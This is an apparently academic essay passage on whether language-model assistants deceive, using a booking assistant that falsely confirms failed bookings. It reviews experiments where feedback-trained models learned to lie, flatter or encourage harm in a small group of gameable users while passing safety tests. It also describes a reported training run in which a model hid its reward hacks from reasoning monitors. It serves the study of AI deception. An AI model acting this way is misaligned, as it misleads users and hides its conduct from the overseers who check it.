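Many biologists also require that deception benefit the deceiver and harm the deceived. Artiga and Paternotte set out an influential version by Brian Skyrms, which starts from a measure of how much a message *m* tells its receiver about a possible state of the world *q*:

I(m, q) = log2( P(q | m) / P(q) )

The measure compares the probability of a state before and after a message arrives. A message carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises that of a false one. Suppose that one booking in ten fails, and that the assistant confirms every successful booking and half of the failed ones. Out of 100 attempts it sends 95 confirmations, of which five are false. A confirmation therefore lowers the probability of failure from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent. When the booking has failed, the confirmation carries log2(0.0526/0.1),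 or about −0.93 bits, about the true state, so it is misinformation.

The formula gives an odd result for an assistant that confirms every attempt. Its confirmations leave the probability of failure at 10 percent, so they carry no information and cannot misinform, even though this assistant tells twice as many falsehoods. That would be reasonable if users had learned to ignore the confirmations, but most trust them because they have received so many true ones elsewhere. The mimicry definition handles this case better because it depends on what the sentence copies, not on this one assistant's record.

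Artiga and Paternotte also reject the requirement that deception benefit the deceiver and harm the target. They accept that deceivers usually gain and their targets usually lose, but they don't see this as part of what deception is. The point matters for AI because *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), a survey by Boyuan Chen and colleagues, defines deception by benefit instead of intention. Under its definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver responds rationally to the belief it produces and the response actually or potentially benefits the sender.

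It is hard to say what an assistant gains by deceiving. Reward is the obvious answer during training, but developers usually stop adjusting a model's weights before they release it, so a released assistant gets no reward for lying to a customer. This makes no difference on a selected-effect account, which also counts a *Photuris* firefly's flash as deceptive on a night when no male comes. The survey's definition also requires the receiver's belief to conflict with the *sender's*. Anyone who applies it must therefore assume that the model has beliefs, even though the definition was supposed to avoid claims about the model's mind.

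### Incentives and causal diagrams

An account of function explains why a behaviour survived. To predict which behaviours training will strengthen, Carroll and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which Tom Everitt and colleagues developed. These diagrams use arrows to show cause and effect among a system's decisions, what it is trained to increase, and the parts of the world that connect the two.

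In the booking case, the decision is the assistant's reply and the quantity to increase is the user's rating. One arrow runs from the tool's error message to the reply, because the assistant can read the error. Another runs from the reply to the user's belief about her booking, and a third from that belief to her rating. The reply also affects the rating through its politeness. No arrow runs directly from the error message to her belief, because she cannot see the message, and none runs from the airline's records to her rating, because she rates the conversation before she reaches the airport.

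Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if its action can affect its reward by changing that thing. The assistant has such an incentive over the user's belief because its reply changes what she believes, and her belief changes the rating.

The path also rewards honesty, since a true "Your flight is booked" raises the rating through the same belief. It rewards a false confirmation because the reply is the user's only source of information, so her rating depends on what she was told rather than on what happened. A developer could show her the tool's result or collect the rating after her flight, and either change would add an arrow that makes a false confirmation risky. Carroll and colleagues describe two broader strategies. Developers can remove an incentive by limiting what the system can do or by heavily penalising influence on people.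 They can also hide the incentive by training the system as though its outputs had no effect on, say, what users believe.

Carroll and colleagues concede that it is often unclear what to include in the diagram. If a developer draws a single box for "user satisfaction" between the reply and the rating, the diagram will show no path through the user's beliefs. The researchers add that incentives depend on the whole training setup, so the reward formula alone is not enough to identify them. For example, the same thumbs-up button encourages different replies depending on what the person pressing it can see.

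### Why training can single out a few users

Training pressure can favour deceiving a small minority of users even when most users dislike deception. Suppose that 2 percent of users reward flattery, and that honest replies score 0.6 with ordinary users and 0.4 with the 2 percent, while flattering replies score 0.3 with ordinary users and 0.9 with the 2 percent.

| Behaviour | Score with the 98% | Score with the 2% | Average |
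|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.596 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.312 |
| Flatters only the 2% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.606 |

The first average is 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4, and the others are calculated the same way. With these scores, flattering everyone would beat honesty only if more than 37.5 percent of users liked flattery. Flattering only the users who like it beats honesty however few they are, so training favours this strategy if the model can tell the users apart.

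The model does not need to identify susceptible users perfectly. Among 1,000 users, it gains 0.5 points for each of the 20 susceptible users it flatters, or 10 points in total. It loses 0.3 points for each ordinary user it flatters by mistake, so it can make 33 mistakes and still gain slightly overall. If it made no mistakes, the average would rise from 0.596 to 0.606, and a developer who watched only the average would have little reason to suspect that the model now treats one group differently.

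### The experiments of Williams and Carroll

In 2024, Williams and colleagues showed that this kind of targeting develops in real language models. They built four simulated settings, divided them into 28 narrower scenarios such as gambling or restaurant reservations, and had another company's model write about 128,000 opening situations.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the simulated users liked | What the model learned |
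|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket or table, but the tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, discourage the booking or ignore the failure |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The experience, if they went ahead | To leave out the dangers |
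| Political questions | Asks about a contested topic and reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. In most settings, a second copy played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the researchers took the top-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They then updated the model using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. They repeated this until the ratings levelled off.

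The original model almost always behaved well, except in some of its replies in the action-advice setting. New behaviour could arise during training only through random variation in the model's replies, and the best-rated behaviour often contradicted the model's safety training. Harmful behaviour nevertheless appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same pattern appeared in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model.

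In the booking setting, the model learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it instead cast doubt on the user's plans, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or kept asking for details as though the tool had not failed. The lies are the clearest case of training pressure, because the setup included no instruction to lie. The attempts to talk users out of their trips are a less clear case, because the simulated error messages also included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error, which may have contributed.

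Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else suitable advice. At first the model could read a note describing the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which might have made them easy to find. The researchers therefore tried a version in which the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to mislead those who liked red. In another version, the model could tell the groups apart only during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

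Two safeguards proved unreliable. The researchers mixed standard safety data into the training, up to three quarters of the total, but this did little to reduce the harm. It improved the model's scores on published safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer who relied on them. The researchers also had a second model filter out harmful conversations before training. This generally helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, which was harder to detect. In two settings the model became consistently harmful even though the filter had let through only borderline examples.

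Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered, which it had not done during training. The model nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even when it had to misread the user's situation to do so, which the researchers call motivated reasoning. Quite often it also expressed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users for the users' own benefit. This looks like evidence of strategy, but written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent. When they asked models to justify harmful replies afterwards, the models explained them away as harmless. An assistant's later explanation of a reply is therefore poor evidence of what produced the reply.

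The users in these experiments were simulated, and a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues answer that their targeting result requires only that a small fraction of real users reward harmful replies. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human evaluators' feedback led models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions. Neither answer gives an estimate of how common such behaviour is in products, but the experiments show that user ratings can produce deception that nobody planned.

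### Competition for customers, voters and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested a different pressure, competition for readers' approval. They had models write sales pitches for real products, statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles, with prompts that told the models to remain truthful. Twenty simulated readers judged two versions of each text, and the researchers fine-tuned the model only on the winning version and the reasoning that had led to it.

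Researchers trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and checked them for five kinds of harmful content, such as misrepresenting a product. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6 percent, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts. Llama's misrepresentation of products rose by 14 percent, but only from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches.

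These results support the idea that competition can push models toward falsehood, but not every rise in falsehood is functional deception. Under the basic training method, Qwen's sales pitches became 57 percent more likely to misrepresent a product, or roughly five more misleading pitches in a test set of 1,024, yet the trained model hardly won any more sales than the original. If the misrepresentation did not help sales, it is hard to argue that training reinforced it because it misled customers. It may have been a side effect of a change in style that readers liked slightly more. The case for functional deception is stronger for Llama, because the trained model's pitches beat the original's in about 56 percent of comparisons. In a separate test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

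El and Zou also tried a second method, which trained the model to predict the readers' thoughts as well as to imitate the winning texts. If deception depended on modelling the audience, this method should have produced more of it. On average, it had about the same effect on harmful content as imitation alone, with differences in both directions, so training on the winning texts was enough to produce deception.

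Reinforcement learning can also reduce deception, as when *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) applies it over whole conversations. This would be expected if rewards helped to cause the deception, although the paper also notes that deceptive behaviour has persisted through both safety training and training on human feedback.

### A penalty that taught silence

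In October 2026 Google reported that, while training a model, it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A reward hack is a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for problems such as reward hacks.

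Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, the terms that usually accompany shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of the model's solutions that go with shortcuts became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A developer who looked only at the drop in shortcut-related terms might have thought the penalty was working.

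If, for example, the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26 percent, from 1,000 to 1,260, the model would have hidden 112 of them at the start and about 459 at the end, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Terminology fell much more, which could mean that the model still mentioned most shortcuts but in fewer or vaguer words. The real numbers may differ because Google's 26 percent refers to signs of shortcuts, not a count of them.

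Google also looked at a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view. In that run, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is better evidence than the change within the first run because it suggests that pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, taught the model to stay silent about them.

Nobody at Google asked for this concealment, and the penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts. Whether it was functional deception depends on what the scorer responded to. If the scorer lowered the mark whenever the reasoning revealed a shortcut, silence earned a higher mark because it gave the scorer a false picture of the solution, much as the false confirmation does with the user. If the scorer reacted only to particular words, the model learned to avoid those words, and misleading the scorer played no part. Dragan and Popa's account,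 in which the penalty was aimed at shortcuts, fits the first description better. In either case, a person who later relied on the reasoning could be misled. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. A developer that now deliberately applies such a penalty has had a public warning, which would make a charge of recklessness easier to support.

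### Incentives, rewards and reasons

An incentive can help predict which behaviour training may strengthen, but it does not prove that training did so, and blaming a falsehood on training pressure therefore requires further evidence. Training may be too brief, the system may have too little data or ability to act on the incentive, or it may settle on a behaviour that no small change improves, as Carroll and colleagues point out. Llama's social media posts won more readers while containing less disinformation, so even strong competition for approval does not always lead to lying. Williams and colleagues also trained models on conversations of up to ten turns, which give a model more room to manipulate, but did not see significantly more harm, apparently because the training was unstable.

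Alex Turner raised a different difficulty in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). Reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it, and Turner argued that a network trained this way need not come to want reward. "The assistant lied to get a thumbs-up" therefore confuses the reason the behaviour exists with the assistant's goal. Similarly, the female *Photuris* firefly's flash exists because it helped her ancestors leave offspring, but she need not be aiming at offspring when she flashes. Turner's argument counts against treating the training signal as the model's own goal. It is compatible with training being the cause of the lie, and with the model having some other goal, such as keeping users on the site.

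A more basic objection is that training cannot intend anything. We can ask the clerk Anscombe's question "Why?", and he can mention his commission and admit that he was wrong. We can explain how a training process led to a false confirmation, but the process has no reasons. The objection is correct, so "training deceived the user" can only be shorthand. On the functional account there is deception here, but the intent belongs to nobody.

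This does not clear the people who ran the training, because they chose what counts as success. In this respect training is more like breeding than like evolution, in which nobody makes that choice. A poultry breeder who keeps the hens with the most eggs under them may end up with hens that steal eggs from their neighbours' nests, without having intended the theft. Like the developer that finds false confirmations in its logs, she can no longer use her lack of intent as an excuse if she notices the theft and keeps breeding from those hens.

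### Changing one signal and training again

An investigator can test whether a reward signal caused a falsehood by training two models from the same starting point and changing only that signal. In the booking case, one model would learn from the ratings of users who cannot see the tool's error and the other from the ratings of users who can. If false confirmations increase only in the first model, the ratings caused them. Each version needs several runs, because chance differences between runs could look like an effect of the ratings. Google's comparison is close to this design, but it used a small run and a "comparable" one, not two runs identical in every other respect.

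Comparing saved copies of a model, or checkpoints, takes less computation because it requires no new training. Williams and colleagues compared their original model with the version that had earned the highest ratings. For the travel assistant, an investigator could give the same failed bookings to the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning and the model after training on user ratings. If the base model already confirmed failed bookings as often as the finished assistant, imitation of human text would be the more likely cause. A sharp rise after training on user ratings would suggest that the ratings were the cause. But a developer often changes several things between one checkpoint and the next, which is one reason why OpenAI could say only that thumbs-up data had probably contributed to the flattery in its GPT-4o update.

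Either comparison can miss deception that targets a few people. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, a random test of 100 conversations has about a 13 percent chance of including none of them. Even in a larger test, averaging may hide the few bad conversations. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language on the model trained with 2 percent gameable users, its scores were no different from the original model's. They conclude that the developer has to examine conversations like those used in training, which outsiders normally cannot obtain.

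Retraining can show where a behaviour came from without showing how it works. If the false confirmations disappear after retraining with raters who can see the tool's error, the original network may still have learned either a reflex or the goal of keeping users on the site.

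## Treating a language model as something with beliefs and aims

Retraining may leave it open whether the booking assistant has a goal, but people judge each other's goals with much the same uncertainty. A customer who decides that the clerk was after his commission infers this from what he said and did. Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief and desire on this everyday method.

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that whether someone has a belief is an objective matter, but that the only way to find out is to adopt a certain method of prediction and see how well it works. His position draws on two common views of belief. In one, having a belief is like having a virus, a fact about a person's insides that a good enough examination would settle. In the other, it is like having talent or style, so whether someone has a belief depends partly on the interests of the person asking.

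### The three stances

Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of, the way a cook knows what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. This works for everything in principle, but is seldom practical for anything complicated. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if somebody has filled the clock with liquid helium, that assumption fails, and predicting what the clock will do requires physics.

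Someone who takes the *intentional stance* toward a system predicts its behavior by treating it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, and then expect it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People routinely do this with chess computers. They reason that the computer will not take a knight because it knows that it would later lose a rook and does not want to. They may not be able to predict its next move, but they can narrow the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

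Dennett gives rules for deciding which beliefs and desires to attribute to a system. It ought to believe the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as an illusion or a liar. People ought to want food, comfort and freedom from pain, and these desires usually need no further reason. It is much less obvious what a language model ought to want.

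The stance also works on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. Dennett holds that any system for which the stance yields many reliable predictions is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He draws no line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that people merely find it useful to describe that way.

Dennett considers the objection that the intentional stance would count everything as having beliefs, even the lectern he is speaking from. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move. But we already knew that it would not move, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit. For something to count as having beliefs, the stance has to let us predict behaviour we could not predict without it.

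A thermostat believes very little. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about heat in particular. If engineers gave it vision, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would become harder to use for anything else, and its beliefs would become more specific. The booking assistant is somewhere in between. It can discuss Lisbon, refunds and missed connections, but if an engineer connected it to a dummy booking tool that returned realistic messages, it might carry on as before for months, whereas a human clerk would soon hear from passengers that their bookings didn't exist.

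### Real patterns

Dennett argues that even if the test of belief is predictive success, beliefs would still exist for observers who could do the physics. Adapting an objection by Robert Nozick, he imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they foresee each motion of his fingers as he dials. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the market would have reacted in the same way. Martians who do not notice this have missed a real pattern in the world, visible only to someone who describes the man as wanting to buy shares.

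Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and an Earthling. A woman on the telephone repeats her caller's news that he will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, then asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling overhears this and predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near collision on the way, so the Earthling's success looks like magic to him.

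The patterns are imperfect. When people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. Two different sets of beliefs and desires may also predict someone's behavior about equally well. Dennett accepts that one pattern does not rule out another, which matters for deciding whose intent lies behind a falsehood.

### Taking the stance in the booking case

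An observer can take the intentional stance towards the travel company, the training process or the model, and each choice yields predictions.

| Taken towards | Beliefs and wants | A prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The travel company | It believes that customers who think they have a seat will stay, and it wants them to stay | If the service desk can no longer repair bookings overnight, the company will drop its instruction to hide failures |
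| The training process | It "knows" which replies users rate highly, and it "wants" high ratings | If raters can see the tool's error, later versions will stop confirming failed bookings |
| The model | It believes that this user will leave if she hears about the error, and it wants her to stay | If she says that she will rebook on the same site anyway, it will tell her the truth |

All three predictions could come true for the same assistant. A company can want to keep its customers and run a model that wants the same, so a journalist who says the assistant meant to mislead the user and a lawyer who says the company did don't necessarily contradict each other. The stance can therefore be used to test each candidate, but not to choose among them.

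By that test, there is little reason to attribute beliefs and aims to the training process, because a simpler description predicts its results just as well. Anyone who knows that training strengthens whatever scores well can work out what will happen when the raters see the error, without saying that the process "knows" or "wants" anything. There is more reason to attribute beliefs and aims to the company, because its managers can think of ways to keep customers that no rule about their past behaviour would cover, and the only practical way to predict what they will do is to ask what they want.

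### Natural selection and borrowed aims

Dennett might still want to speak of reasons in the training process, since he does so for evolution. He calls natural selection "Mother Nature", a designer who had reasons for the things she made, although he knows that no mind was at work. *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (Dennett, 1993) replies to two critics on this link between evolution and explanations in terms of purpose. In this sense, the firefly's false signal has a reason that belongs to nobody, since no firefly or designer ever thought of it. The false booking confirmation could have the same kind of reason.

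Dennett's view of evolution also led him into a dispute with the philosopher John Searle. Searle held that human thoughts are about things in their own right, which philosophers call intrinsic or original intentionality, whereas a computer's intentionality is derived from its programmer, as a shopping list's is from its writer (summarised in Nanay 2006). Most defenders of thinking machines reply that a computer's intentionality is not derived, but Dennett replied that ours is derived too, because natural selection designed us.

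Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, begins his argument with a vending machine that detects American quarters. If its owner ships it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight, the state that used to register a quarter now registers a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a slug. What the state is about depends on the job that people give the machine. He then imagines someone who wants to sleep, frozen in a capsule, until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy and deal with other robots for centuries, so its builder must let it form plans that nobody foresaw. Searle would have to say that the robot's aims are merely the sleeper's. But on a familiar description of evolution, human bodies are machines that genes built for their own protection, so the same reasoning would imply that our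 aims are not our own either.

Nanay objects that this misunderstands how natural selection works, and the comparison has a weak point, because the sleeper has wishes and genes have none. But the argument doesn't require natural selection to be a real designer. It requires only the point about the robot, that an aim can come from somebody else and still guide the thing that has it. Hendler and Hilbert may therefore be right that every aim in a language model comes from people, but the model could still be the one acting on it. Whether the model has any aims is a separate question.

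### Libraries, librarians and invented names

Some researchers think that language models have no beliefs or desires and that their behaviour can be explained without any. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald examine a version of this idea that they trace to the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who compares language models to libraries and printing presses. A photocopied biography of Shakespeare refers to him because its author did, even if the page blew into the copier by accident. A language model can write new sentences, but its words and the patterns for combining them sensibly come from human text. On this account, when an assistant falsely tells a user "Your flight is booked", the sentence gets its meaning from the people who wrote such things before, and the assistant no more means to deceive the user than a copier would.

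Lederman and Mahowald think that the account works for most text but has difficulty explaining new names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about a "Marion Starlight" who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The figure is plausibly Robespierre, but no text in the training data calls him by that name, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from human writing.

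They then look for a person whose intentions could make the name refer to him, and find a difficulty with each candidate. Human raters cannot be essential, because models that never received ratings can probably do the task too. The builders may have made the model for some other purpose. There may be no user with relevant intentions, since a program could generate prompts at random and happen to produce this one. Readers are the most promising candidates, but a theory that relies on them also seems to imply that a frog's croak has meaning if it sounds like "rain" and reliably comes before rain. If the model itself has intentions, the ordinary theory of how people introduce names applies to it.

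This is evidence for a modest kind of intention. The two authors rely on *interpretationism*, the view of Dennett and Donald Davidson that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that spiders and sardines may qualify on this view, which does not require consciousness. Martin and Mercer's point that language models lack human self-awareness therefore does not rule out intentions in this sense, though it may be a good reason to reject interpretationism. Intending to call Robespierre by a new name is also very different from intending to mislead somebody.

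### Many beliefs and one desire

Even a generous observer may find it easier to credit a model with beliefs than with aims. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) contrasts "deep" theories, which treat beliefs as internal states that cause behaviour, with "shallow" ones like Dennett's, which treat them as dispositions of the whole system. He deliberately chose a shallow theory, which favours the machines, and then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, about the novelist Balzac.

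A language model told Frankish that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that Sally, who wanted to see the town where her favourite author, Balzac, had married, should go there. Frankish argues that one could have predicted these answers only by attributing to the model the belief that the wedding took place in Berdychiv. On another trial the model answered Paris, and he admits that models sometimes give answers that cannot be interpreted in this way.

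Frankish follows Dennett's rule that we should attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs, but he cannot see what a language model would gain by informing, advising or persuading anyone. He compares it to a chess computer, for which the most economical desire to attribute is simply a desire to play chess. A language model, he proposes, wants to play the "chat game", in which a player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply in a way that is informative, truthful, relevant and clear. He calls the model "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" because it has a vast number of beliefs but only this one desire.

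If he is right, the third claim, that the model intends the deception, is false of every chatbot. The assistant does not even assert that the flight is booked. It is only making a move in a game, and a poor one, given the rule about truthfulness. However, Williams and colleagues trained a model that singled out the few users who rewarded harmful replies. A wish to be cooperative does not predict this behaviour, but a wish for approval does, and so does a reflex triggered by a cue such as the user's favourite colour.

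Frankish also explains why we should attribute more desires to people than to chatbots. A person's speech is part of a much larger pattern of actions, and only a wider range of desires makes sense of the whole pattern. This reason weakens as assistants start to act, because an assistant that books flights, moves money and files complaints also has a pattern of actions, though a smaller one.

### Why models are harder to read than animals

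Smith and colleagues take a pragmatic version of the stance, in which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. Programmers do this easily when they decide that a coding assistant "thinks" they are using one software tool, tell it they are using another and ask it to try again.

Knowing two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions often reveals the third. With animals, observers can usually guess the desire. A dog near unattended food probably wants to eat it, so what the dog does shows whether it believes that anyone is watching. With a language model, researchers don't know which drives to assume, if there are any, so they have to infer both beliefs and desires from actions alone. An assistant that confirms a failed booking may know that it failed and want the user to stay, or it may want to be helpful and have misread the error.

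Models also lack a clear boundary between speaking and acting, at least when they only converse. People catch liars by noticing that their actions conflict with their words. If the booking assistant tells the user that her flight is booked and then sends the service desk a report of a failed booking, the report shows that it did not believe what it told her. A chatbot without tools can only produce more text, and if two of its statements conflict, it is unclear which one expresses its belief. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying systems that take real actions.

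Work on systems built around language models has made it more natural to speak of aims. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses Smallville, a simulated town in which a language model reads each character's memories and goals from a file and plans the character's day. One character, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, met and invited every other resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. An observer who ignored this goal would have nothing to connect the character's many conversations.

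A programmer wrote that goal into the file, as the travel company might write "keep customers on the site" into a system prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, count this as a reason against attributing beliefs and intentions to agents in general. Coding agents now break large tasks into steps, test their work and revise their plans when something fails, which makes it natural to describe them as having beliefs and intentions. But users set their goals, each session usually starts with no memory of earlier ones, and their behaviour reflects several layers of training and instruction with no clear order of priority. The first objection seems the weakest, because the robot that guards the sleeper also got its aim from somebody else. The lack of a stable set of priorities is more serious, because the stance assumes one.

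### Unstable answers

Murray Shanahan and others have pointed out that small changes in wording can make a model behave very differently, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Someone who wants to reach Lisbon will try the train if the flight is full. But if an assistant lies to keep a user on the site when she writes "my flight" and tells the truth when she writes "the flight", it is hard to see either reply as a means to an end.

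There are two possible explanations for why a language model says different things in different conversations. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that the one that plays chess has no connection with the one that wrote poetry, though each is consistent enough while it lasts. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may run through all the conversations, and the model says different things because it does not say what it believes. On the second reading, inconsistency is evidence of lying.

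Explaining a model's contradictions as lies is useful only if the explanation makes predictions. If every contradiction counts as a lie, no contradiction can be evidence that the model lacks beliefs, and attributing beliefs to it is no more useful than attributing them to a lectern. If the proposed motive is to please users, for example, it should predict what the model tells each user. Goldstein and Levinstein call for research on how stable a model's strategies remain as prompts change. They think the evidence is strong that language models represent the world internally, but inconclusive on whether they have beliefs and desires.

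### Denials

Shanahan has also warned against loose talk about language models. He suggests that when a user asks a model who first walked on the Moon, it is really answering the question of which words are likely to come next, given the patterns in human text. Words such as "knows" and "believes" are harmless shorthand when applied to a simple gadget, because nobody takes them literally, but they are riskier for a system that talks like a person. The warning is a good one, but it does not show that the shorthand is false. A physicist could also describe the clerk's answer as the outcome of events in his neurons, and the clerk might still know who walked on the Moon.

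*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026), a paper on moral responsibility, makes a more complete denial. Keshet argues that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action and regard it as its own, and that this requires intrinsic intentionality. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, whereas a thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room has only malfunctioned, because the reading means nothing to the thermometer. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. They calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a random draw picks one. In his view, the draw makes the output vary but does not make the model its author.

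Keshet is right about the random draw, but an assistant's aims, if it has any, would show in the probabilities. Suppose the chance of a false confirmation is 90 percent when an honest answer would lose the customer and 5 percent when it would not. The random draw determines which answer one user reads, but it does not explain the difference between the two figures. Keshet also says developers do not use sampling in training, which is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, which produced the false confirmation in the ratings case.

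Keshet replies to Dennett's followers that the intentional stance is a way of modelling behaviour, and that treating a system as if it had beliefs does not make those beliefs mean anything to the system. Dennett would answer that nobody has found a principled place to draw the line between real and as-if beliefs. Neither side can settle this by experiment, but much of the dispute over deception does not depend on it. Keshet concludes that blame stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions, and somebody could accept that while also holding that the model pursues an aim. People similarly assume that a dog wants their food without holding it legally responsible for taking it.

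A third objection is that behaviour alone does not settle what happens inside a system. Smith and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Ned Block a machine that is nothing but an enormous table of stored replies. It could behave like a strategic deceiver, but looking up an entry involves no planning. Anyone who thinks that the table deceives nobody must require something more than predictable behaviour, such as the right kind of internal process. Interpretationists do not require this, and Frankish says that the attitudes he attributes may be nowhere explicitly encoded. So even if the intentional stance predicted the assistant's behaviour perfectly, that would not prove that the assistant has a represented goal. To show that it does, researchers have to look inside the network or find behaviour that only such a goal could plausibly explain.

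### Network, conversation and persona

The claim that "the model itself" intended something is ambiguous, because the phrase can refer to several things. Frankish notes in a footnote that GPT-4 as an abstract design cannot cause anything, so he attributes beliefs to a physical copy of the network running on a server, though he sees a case for attributing them to the short-lived activity that makes up a single chat. A third candidate is the persona, the character that the network produces in conversation. Smith and colleagues describe the usual persona as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and note that models readily take on other roles.

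Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe everything a chatbot does as role play, and they use the game of twenty questions to show how it differs from a person's. A person playing the game thinks of an object and answers questions about it, but a chatbot need not have settled on one. If the user asks it to reveal the object, then goes back and asks again from the same point, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Similarly, the conversation up to the failed booking may be compatible with both an honest assistant and a smooth-talking one, and the chatbot may reply as one on the first attempt and as the other on the next.

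An actor playing Iago tells lies, but the intent behind them is Iago's. The actor only wants to perform well. Something similar could be true of the booking assistant. The travel company's system prompt describes an agent who never admits to a failure, and the network produces that character, whose aim is to keep the customer calm. If the company replaced the prompt, the same network would produce a character without that aim. Frankish's chat game would then describe the network, a player whose only aim is to play, and the character could have other aims.

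The comparison with an actor fails in two places. First, Iago deceives Othello, who is also a character, and the audience knows it is watching a play. The traveller doesn't know she is dealing with a character, and she may arrive at the airport without a seat. Second, an actor has a life outside the part. If a fire breaks out in the theatre, he stops playing Iago and leaves, but nobody has shown that a network has any concerns of its own behind its characters. The intent may therefore belong only to the character. In the instruction case, this points back to the company, which wrote the part and presented it to a customer who did not know it was one.

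The ratings case is less simple because nobody wrote a deceptive character for the model to play. In 2026 Anthropic researchers proposed the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a network to produce many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If that is right, rewarding false confirmations might shift the assistant towards the kind of character who tells customers what they want to hear, and that character would probably also mislead them about refunds and baggage fees. If the false confirmations were only a reflex, they should be limited to bookings. Smith and colleagues mention experiments in which the effects of training on one kind of bad behaviour spread more widely than anyone expected.

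### When the stance earns its keep

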